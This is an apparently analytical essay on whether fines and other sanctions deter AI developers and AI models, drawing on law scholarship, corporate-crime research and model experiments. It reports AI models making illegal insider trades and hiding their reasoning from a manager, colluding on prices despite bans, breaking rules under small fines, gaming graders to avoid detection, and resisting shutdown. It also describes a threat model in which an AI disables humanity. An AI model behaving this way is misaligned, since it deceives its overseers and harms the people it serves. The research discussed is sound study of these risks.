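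There is some evidence that companies respond to powers a regulator has not yet used. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI all signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models before the Commission could fine them. But signing required little of them and earned them lighter scrutiny, and Meta did not sign.

The Commission's record with online platforms is another guide. It opened a case against X under the Digital Services Act in December 2023, within months of the rules taking effect for large platforms, and fined the company €120 million two years later. Christoph believes that early cases like this made platforms take compliance more seriously, but does not measure the effect. An AI provider will often have replaced its model before a two-year case ends. The prospect of a fine may influence how the company tests its next model, but protecting people from the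 current one would require restricting it before the case ends.

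## Whether AI models respond to penalties

Some legal scholars have asked whether the law could punish an AI model itself and not only the people who control it. Researchers have tested how language models behave when their instructions mention a penalty. Many models change their decisions, but several broke a rule more often when their instructions mentioned a small, unlikely fine than when they mentioned no fine.

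### Penalties in training and threats in instructions

In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a developer scores what a model does and uses the scores to adjust its weights. In a simple version, each adjustment depends on r − b, where r is the score for an action and b is the average score. A penalty lowers r, and if r falls below b, the action becomes less likely. The change lasts because it is in the weights, and anyone who copies the weights also copies the change.

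A threat in a trained model's instructions does not change the model's weights. It affects the model's behavior only while it is part of the text the model is processing. The next conversation starts without the threat unless someone repeats it or the system stores a note of it.

The deterrence condition also applies to training, with points in place of dollars. If cheating on a task earns 2 extra points and the grader catches 10% of cheating, the penalty has to exceed 20 points, or training will make cheating more common. Even a large penalty discourages only what the grader can detect. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) notes that AI agents tend to "game" measurements by finding shortcuts, so a penalty may teach a model to avoid detection rather than stop cheating.

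Switching off one copy of a model does not by itself teach the other copies anything, because copies don't automatically share experiences. A person, by contrast, may remember for years that a colleague went to prison. OpenAI's shutdown of the models behind the attack on Hugging Face did not change the weights of its other models. A shutdown can influence another model only if it is covered in that model's training, for example through news stories, or if someone mentions it in the model's instructions. Shutting down a copy may still be worthwhile because it stops that copy from doing more harm, and it may deter the company that ran it.

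### Whether the law should punish an AI

In 2015 Swiss police seized a program called Random Darknet Shopper, along with the Ecstasy and the Hungarian passport it had bought online for an art exhibition. In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch (2019) use the case to introduce the harder question of what the law should do when a machine does something that would be a crime if a person did it, but no identifiable person is criminally to blame.

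Abbott and Sarch think that punishing an AI system could deter others and express public condemnation. They still reject the idea, because it would require radical legal changes and might encourage claims that AI systems have rights. They think modest changes to the criminal law for people, perhaps with wider civil liability, would bring much the same benefits. In reply to the usual objection that an AI system has no guilty mind, they point out that criminal law already punishes companies. A court can attribute an employee's intent to the company, and some offences require no intent.

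But these alternatives only work if there is someone to prosecute or sue. If volunteers around the world wrote a program that now runs without an owner, its victims may have no one to sue. Punishing the program would rarely solve this problem, because a program that nobody controls is hard to switch off.

Mulligan (2018), in *Revenge against Robots*, defends acting against the machine for the victim's sake. In her example, a charity immediately pays an injured pedestrian's costs, while the driver walks away and may never think about the accident again. The pedestrian may still feel wronged, as the payment does not provide "satisfaction", by which Mulligan means restoring the balance of power and standing between victim and wrongdoer. She argues that people hurt by a self-driving car may direct their anger at the car, and that blaming it is reasonable because an autonomous robot, like an animal,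 causes its own actions.

Studies that Mulligan herself cites give the best reason to doubt that punishing a machine would satisfy victims. One found that revenge can prolong anger because it keeps the offender in the victim's thoughts. Another found that revenge satisfies people when the offender not only suffers but recognises why. A car gives no sign of such recognition, and a chatbot's apology is poor evidence of it because a chatbot can apologise on request. Mulligan accepts that a court's public finding can also satisfy a victim, and a court can make that finding against a company without destroying a machine that investigators may need to examine. It is also unclear how many victims want the machine punished. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) treats the public desire to punish AI as a subject with many open questions.

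*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) considers future AI systems that pursue long-term goals of their own. If such a system owns nothing and expects people to shut it down anyway, the law can offer it little incentive to behave. The article models this as a prisoner's dilemma in which humans and the AI system each do better by disabling the other, whatever the other does, although the conflict harms both. A right not to be needlessly harmed, which some animals have, would change little. Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue.

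The argument depends on the value of future trade. Suppose that disabling humanity would be worth 80 to an AI, while peaceful trade would be worth 10 a year. If the AI values each year 10% less than the year before, the trade is worth 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100 in total, so peace is the better choice. If the AI has no right to own what it earns, it has no such income to lose.

An AI that wants to keep its property has a reason to avoid penalties, but it may be able to avoid them without obeying the law. *Superintelligence and Law* quotes a prediction that an AI with the goal of "maximum profit legally" would find loopholes, some of them beyond human comprehension. It concludes that an approach based on sanctions "will surely fail" in that situation. If nobody notices a violation, the AI won't be penalized, however much it owns. Penalties on an AI's property would also be hard to apply to today's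 models, because it is unclear which of a thousand running copies would own the bank account.

### Experiments with games and markets

In 2023 Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn made GPT-4 the trader in a simulated company and varied, among other things, the stated risk of being caught. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) recounts that the model made an illegal insider trade under pressure to perform, then hid its reasoning from its manager. Strong instructions against this reduced the deception but did not eliminate it. The study tested one model, now well out of date, but later studies have tested many more.

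In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven AI agents play 15 rounds of a sharing game. In each round, an agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pot, which grew by 60% before the group split it equally. Agents first chose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that did not. In the sanctioning group, an agent could spend one token to take three from another member or to give another member one.

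In this game, a little punishment is enough to deter a selfish player who expects it. If all seven agents are in one group, a player who contributes 20 tokens gets back 20 × 1.6 / 7, or about 4.6, so keeping them gains the player about 15.4. If each of the other six then spends one token on punishment, the player loses 18.

| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward |
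|---|---|---|---|
| People, in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | 92.9% in the final rounds | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium setting | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |

Llama cooperated about as much as people did, with very little punishment. The possibility of punishment may have helped, but rewards may explain the cooperation instead. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early model trained to reason at length, mostly avoided the sanctioning group, and wrote in its reasoning that without enforcement it could maximise its payoff by contributing nothing. A selfish player behaves this way when there are no sanctions, but the result does not show how o1-mini responds to sanctions, because the agents chose their own groups and decided whether to punish. A better test would assign agents to groups at random and fix the punishment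 in advance.

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) came closer to this by adding an outside enforcer. Two firms run by AI models sold two products and could collude by each concentrating on a different one. The researchers compared an unregulated market, one in which the firms' instructions banned collusion, and one with automatic enforcement. The enforcement program looked for signs of collusion and responded with warnings, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and finally suspension.

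| Market (90 runs each) | Runs with severe collusion | Average total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 50.0% | 79,829 |
| Written ban | 44.4% | 76,711 |
| Warnings, fines and suspensions | 5.6% | 66,815 |

The written ban did little to reduce collusion, and when GPT-5 Mini ran both firms, average collusion was higher with the ban than without it. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) also found that DeepSeek-R1 agents tended to collude on prices despite instructions not to.

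Enforcement made a large difference, but the enforcer acted in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines, nearly five per run. The experiment is therefore better evidence that models adjust to frequent fines than that a distant threat deters them. The firms also received a notice each round with their status and advice on how to recover it, which might have helped even without the fines. The enforcer watched for the same concentration and specialisation that the researchers used to measure collusion, so the firms may partly have adapted to the measure. The 16% fall in profit suggests a real change in the market, though the fines themselves may account for some of it.

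Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also suggest training models on the record of warnings and fines. A penalty, which now affects only the game in which it is imposed, would then change the model's weights.

### Fines of different sizes

Okamoto and colleagues tested the deterrence condition more directly. Twelve models acted as a company's purchasing assistant and recommended a toner cartridge supplier under a state regulation that favoured suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so breaking the rule saved $2,400.

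The instructions mentioned no fine, or one of three:

- a small fine of $2,400, with an audit "unlikely but possible"
- a medium fine of $4,800, with an audit "possible"
- a large fine of $7,200, with an audit "likely"

The researchers took these phrases to mean chances of about 20%, 50% and 80%, which made the expected fines $480, $2,400 and $5,760. Only the largest expected fine exceeded the saving.

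Several models complied less when the instructions mentioned a small fine than when there was no fine, although a selfish buyer should comply least when there is no fine. The table shows how often five of these models chose a certified supplier when the instructions stated the regulation as a command and when they only noted that it existed.

| Model | Command, no fine | Command, small fine | Neutral wording, no fine | Neutral wording, small fine |
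|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% | 71% | 20% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 60% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 93% | 93% | 40% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 100% | 100% | 81% | 50% |

With a command and a large fine, Gemini returned to 100% compliance. Okamoto and colleagues compare the pattern to a study of daycare centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they saw it as a price. Five of the twelve models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, did not show this pattern and complied every time with a command and a small fine. Each figure is based on at most 25 trials, so small differences mean little, but a fall from 100% to 34% is much too large to be chance.

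The price explanation is plausible but unproven. The models were told about the small fine and that audits were unlikely, and they may have reacted to the low chance of an audit rather than to the fine. Because the fine and the chance of an audit always rose together, the experiment also can't separate the effect of the fine's size (S) from that of the chance of an audit (p). Testing a small but certain fine would help settle both questions.

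The same study shows how punishing one party might deter copies of a model elsewhere. When the instructions added that a peer company had been fined, compliance under a small fine rose from 8% to 92% for Grok and from 12% to 80% for Gemini. But this effect depended on someone putting the news in the instructions. Other pressures could also outweigh a fine. When an employee mentioned an urgent deadline, every model's compliance fell to 9% or less under neutral wording and a small fine.

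Models respond to penalties more reliably when they are given the expected payoff of each option. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models chose from a menu of reports that ranged from truthful to concealing everything. The truthful report had the highest expected payoff under one audit rule, and concealment had the highest under another. When the menu listed the expected payoffs, the models overwhelmingly chose the report with the highest one. When they had only a description of the audit rule, they chose the truthful report much less often. Laws do not list expected payoffs, so the result from the description alone is probably the better guide to how a model would respond to a real penalty.

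More capable models may also comply because they are better at following rules, rather than because of the fines. *Business Arena* (2026), a simulated marketplace, fines agents that trade without required approvals. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had no penalised violations, while MiniMax M2.5 averaged 22.7 violations and $51,750 in fines.

### What role-play can show about real use

In the purchasing test, the company would have paid the fine, and the assistant had nothing at stake. The results therefore show how a model weighs its user's costs, not whether it fears punishment. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) starts from the premise that an AI agent "has nothing to gain or lose", so pressure can influence it only as information. In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found that neither threats against the model nor offers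 of a tip meaningfully changed scores on difficult academic tests. But a threat can't supply knowledge that a model lacks, so these scores reveal little about whether threats affect obedience.

A violation in a simulation shows that a model can break the rule under those conditions, not how often it will do so in actual use. The model may treat a tiny fine as a hint about how the scenario is meant to go. Okamoto and colleagues set their test in an ordinary workplace chat to make it look less like a test, but they also made the uncertified suppliers cheaper, faster and better. The differences between conditions are more informative than the absolute rates, because the same artificial setting affects both conditions being compared. Live Science's *Threaten an AI chatbot and it will lie* describes tests in which models resisted shutdown or sabotaged scripts to keep working, and those results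 call for similar caution.

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* argues that simulations are justified because nobody can measure collusion precisely in a real market, where demand is unknown. This argument is reasonable for research on prices but weaker for research on fines, which a company could run on a real purchasing agent. The company could randomly vary the wording of the agent's instructions, record which suppliers it recommends, and have a person check each order before it goes out.

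Until such trials exist, the experiments are most useful to people who write models' instructions. Okamoto and colleagues advise stating regulations as commands and, for models like Gemini, leaving out the size of the fine. They also found that such instructions work much better on some models than others, so a company would have to test its own model and keep checking individual purchases.

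## Which sanctions deter companies

Penalties for harm caused by AI fall mostly on companies, and there is only weak evidence that punishment alone makes companies obey the law. Researchers have found somewhat more consistent effects when authorities combined several kinds of measures. Almost none of this research concerns AI developers.

### Reviews of corporate crime

*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) pooled 80 estimates from 58 studies of corporate offending. It compared laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy (such as inspections) and combinations of these. Among the single measures, only regulatory policy significantly reduced offending by companies, and that result varied with the type of study. Combined measures had a consistent effect on companies and the individuals who work for them. The paper recommends regular inspections that include some cooperation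 with the industry or education for it.

*Corporate Crime Deterrence*, an earlier review by the same team (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), shows that the effects are small. The table gives its average correlations for companies at a single point in time. A positive number means that more enforcement went with less offending.

| Measure | Estimates | Average correlation | 95% confidence interval |
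|---|---|---|---|
| Punitive sanctions | 10 | 0.083 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| Regulatory policy | 18 | −0.061 | −0.18 to 0.06 |
| Combined measures | 6 | 0.114 | 0.01 to 0.22 |

A correlation of 0.114 accounts for about 1.3% of the variation in offending. Combined measures are the only category with a statistically significant effect, but their confidence interval overlaps almost entirely with that for punitive sanctions. The evidence that combined measures work is therefore a little firmer than the evidence for punishment alone, but it doesn't establish that they work better.

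The estimated effect of regulatory policy on offending depends on the method. Eight estimates that compared groups of companies showed a large reduction. One possible reason the results differ is that more inspections can uncover more offences, raising the recorded number even while the true number falls.

Simpson and colleagues also found that studies with weaker designs tended to report larger effects. An evidence map of research on the rule of law rates confidence in the 2014 review as high and in the 2016 review as low, so the 2014 review, which is less encouraging, is probably the better guide.

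### Certainty and severity

In the deterrence condition, doubling the chance of a sanction has the same effect as doubling its size. But criminologists who study individual offenders have generally found that the chance of being caught matters more than the severity of the penalty. Many people don't know the penalty for a crime, and a few extra years at the end of a long sentence may seem remote when they commit it.

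A company's lawyers can look up the maximum fine, but the managers who take a risk may have left by the time the company pays for it. Once a fine exceeds a company's assets, only a higher chance of being caught can add to the threat. Simpson and colleagues note that corporate offenders generally face a low risk of detection, and that fines are often smaller than the harm. There is usually room to raise both the chance of detection and the fines.

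### What recalls cost on the stock market

A recall could deter a car maker by lowering its share price, even though it carries no fine. In 1985 the economists Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman estimated that shareholders lost about twelve times the direct cost of a recall. They found an average abnormal return, the change in a share's price beyond what investors would normally expect, of −2.48% from five trading days before a recall to five days after.

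Three years later, Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly reanalysed the data. They dropped recalls that overlapped with others, because a fall in the share price could be due to either recall. Only 29 recalls remained, and their average loss of 0.31% was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Stephan's undergraduate thesis, *The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices* (2018), compares the two studies and tests 201 recalls from 1980 to 2016, each of more than 250,000 vehicles. The average abnormal return was a gain of 0.3%, with a margin of error of roughly 0.7 percentage points. This is consistent with a small average loss, but not with one near 2.48%.

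Recalls may hurt a company's share price only in some circumstances. In *The Deterrent to Dubious Corporate Behavior*, Bromiley and Marcus (1989) studied 91 major car recalls that the *Wall Street Journal* had not hinted at beforehand. Share prices fell, but a rebound after about a week cancelled most of the loss. Losses were largely confined to Chrysler, a vulnerable company, and to 1977–78, when NHTSA enforced the recall law vigorously. Bromiley and Marcus concluded that the stock market does not deter companies from making defective cars unless managers think a recall is very likely.

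Managers would also have to notice the pattern, which is hard to see in individual cases. A financial officer at Ford observed that the company's shares fell on the day it was acquitted in a trial over the Pinto, and rose after it announced a quarterly loss. He decided that the share price was an unreliable guide to performance.

Some recalls do cost companies far more than the repair. *Market Overreaction to Product Recall Revisited* examined the recall of Firestone tyres linked to rollover accidents in Ford Explorers. The market value of Ford and of Bridgestone, which made the tyres, initially fell by far more than the direct cost of the recall. The fall was close to worst-case estimates that included lawsuits and the cost of complying with regulation, so investors were apparently reacting to what might follow the recall.

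Early estimates of this kind may also be too high in other fields. *Financial Crime and Punishment*, a meta-analysis of 111 studies, found that published estimates of how far companies' share prices fell after they disclosed financial crimes were exaggerated more than threefold.

A recall might improve a maker's conduct even if it doesn't hurt the share price. Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert's *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents* followed 27 car makers from 1995 to 2011 and found that larger recalls led to fewer injuries and fewer recalls later. Engineers may simply have learned from the defect. Some improvement is also likely after an unusually bad year, whatever the maker does.

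### The day-care experiment

A small penalty can make matters worse, as it did for some of the AI models that recommended toner suppliers. The best-known example comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), which recorded late pick-ups at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. After four weeks, six centres chosen at random began charging 10 shekels (about $2.70) for each child whose parents were at least ten minutes late. They dropped the fine at the start of week 17. The table averages the published figures for each group.

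| Period | Late pick-ups a week, six centres with the fine | Late pick-ups a week, four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–16, with the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and did not fall when the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini argue that the parents' contract did not say what would happen if they were late, so parents who worried that the centre might eventually exclude their child had a reason to be punctual. From the fine, parents learned that the worst consequence was 10 shekels, less than a babysitter charged for an hour, and they still knew this after the fine ended.

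Other researchers have not always found the same effect. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described a similar situation in online surveys, and respondents expected to be late less often when there was a fine. Survey answers are weaker evidence than actual pick-up times. But lateness also did not rise in a French city that based its fine on the length of the delay and the parents' income, and could exclude children as a last resort.

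The experiment applies only partly to companies. Detection was certain in Haifa, the wrong was mild, and some parents probably felt guilty about keeping a teacher late. A company's managers may feel no such guilt about a paperwork violation, so a fine would destroy less goodwill. The point about information applies more directly. A company that is unsure how a regulator will react may be more careful than one that has seen a list of small fines. A regulator can avoid this problem by stating that a fine does not rule out harsher measures, such as suspending a permit.

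### Technology companies and unpaid fines

Orders against large technology companies have not always prevented further violations. Google paid $22.5 million in 2012 to settle FTC charges that it had broken a privacy order from the year before. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle similar charges over a 2012 order, and Twitter paid $150 million in 2022 over a 2011 order. These three prominent cases make it hard to argue that a first order is enough, but they can't show how often companies reoffend, especially since the FTC watches companies under an order more closely than others.

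Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many US technology companies in the EU, had imposed about €4.5 billion in privacy fines by September 2026. Companies had paid barely €20 million of that, less than 0.5%, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). A court must confirm each fine before it becomes payable.

Delay makes a fine cheaper. The Irish Times' *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs* (2026) traces the fine to complaints made as early as 2018. If Google earns 10% a year on its money, setting aside about €187 million in 2018 would have been enough to pay €400 million eight years later. Google had already changed several of its data practices before the decision. The prospect of a fine may have contributed, as may other cases or Google's own business plans.

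Clearview AI has shown that a company can ignore European fines. According to noyb, an Austrian privacy group, authorities in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands fined Clearview a total of about €100 million for collecting people's photos without a legal basis. Clearview neither challenged these decisions nor complied with them, and the authorities found no way to enforce them against a company based in the US. If Clearview foresaw this, the expected cost of the fines was close to zero, whatever their size. Clearview did give up a 23% stake to settle a lawsuit in the US, where courts could reach its assets.

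The UK is the exception, because Clearview contested the penalty there. The Information Commissioner fined it more than £7.5 million in May 2022 and served an enforcement notice. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the Commissioner had no jurisdiction, but a higher tribunal partly reversed this in October 2025 (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). The Court of Appeal began hearing Clearview's challenge on 19 October 2026. The company argues that its technology does not monitor people's behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). Clearview has reason to exaggerate that threat in court, but it probably does fear losing its database more than a fine it may never pay.

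In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. If convicted, executives could face prison, particularly if they travel to Europe, and the company's lack of European assets would not protect them.

### Why AI developers may respond differently

Most of the research covers industries with many companies and frequent, countable violations, but only a few companies develop the most capable AI models. An average across hundreds of firms is weak evidence of how one unusual chief executive will react. When a regulator sanctions one of these AI companies, researchers also have few similar companies to compare it with.

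Fast growth weakens fines based on past revenue. If a company's revenue triples in a year, a fine of 3% of the previous year's revenue comes to 1% of the current year's. Growth also makes it more expensive to stop for a safety check, since competitors may win customers in the meantime. An order to stop selling a model becomes a heavier sanction as the company grows, without any change in the law.

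Car makers face recalls every year, so their managers can learn how regulators and customers respond. The worst harms from AI may be very rare, and a developer could neglect a precaution for years without causing one. Its managers would have little experience from which to learn that they were taking too much risk.

Many violations also happen where only the developer can see them, such as inside a test environment. The chance of a sanction then depends largely on what the company reports, and the threat of a heavy sanction can discourage reporting. Inspectors with access to the company's records could make detection more likely without relying on its honesty. The mixed results for regulatory policy offer some support for this, though inspecting a factory is easier than judging whether a developer has contained its models.

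### Punitive damages for near misses

Companies are least able to compensate victims after a catastrophe. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, writes in Noema that if an AI system killed a million people, the compensation would bankrupt its developer.

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes using punitive damages in smaller cases to make developers pay in advance for the risk of catastrophes they could not afford to compensate. Suppose a developer worth $1 billion has near misses that each cause $10 million in harm, and one catastrophe causing $100 billion in harm occurs for every 1,000 near misses. Adding a thousandth of the catastrophe's harm to each near miss brings the average to $110 million. The developer expects to pay only $11 million per near miss: $10 million in compensation plus a thousandth of the $1 billion it would lose in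 a catastrophe. Punitive damages of $99 million per near miss would make up the difference.

Nobody knows how many near misses occur for each catastrophe. If there were 10,000, the right award would be $9.9 million instead of $99 million. US constitutional law is another obstacle, because the Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should seldom exceed a single-digit multiple of compensation. The $99 million award is 9.9 times the compensation, and the award would rise to 99 times if there were only 100 near misses for each catastrophe.

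Weil concedes that the scheme would not deter catastrophes unlikely to follow smaller incidents. If a model behaved well until it caused a disaster, courts would have nothing to penalise beforehand. Developers might also prevent the small incidents without making a catastrophe much less likely, a problem raised in the discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*. Weil would therefore allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways to prevent the small harm would also reduce the large risk. Isolating a test environment from the internet would probably qualify because it guards against both minor and major break-ins, but blocking a list of websites that agents had attacked before would not.

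### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry more liability insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities increase, according to an announcement of a talk by him (Harvard College, 2026). The insurance would provide money for victims and give insurers a reason to examine a developer's precautions before anything goes wrong. An insurer could raise the premium or refuse cover if the developer did not allow the examination.

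Shavell's condition for liability insurance is that insurers can judge how careful their customers are. This is hard to meet for AI catastrophes, because insurers usually set premiums from past claims and there have been none. No plausible policy would cover the worst cases, so insurance cannot replace the punitive damages that Weil proposes for them. A high insurance requirement could also keep out small developers whose models pose little risk, although tying the required coverage to a model's capabilities should reduce this problem.

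Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see liability mostly as a way to fill gaps until regulators have proper powers. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the central problem, that developers impose risks on other people. He is right that without liability, a regulator would have to know which precautions to demand. But a lawsuit needs a plaintiff who knows about the harm, and victims of AI agents may not. Punitive damages for near misses would therefore depend on a reporting duty that a regulator would have to enforce.
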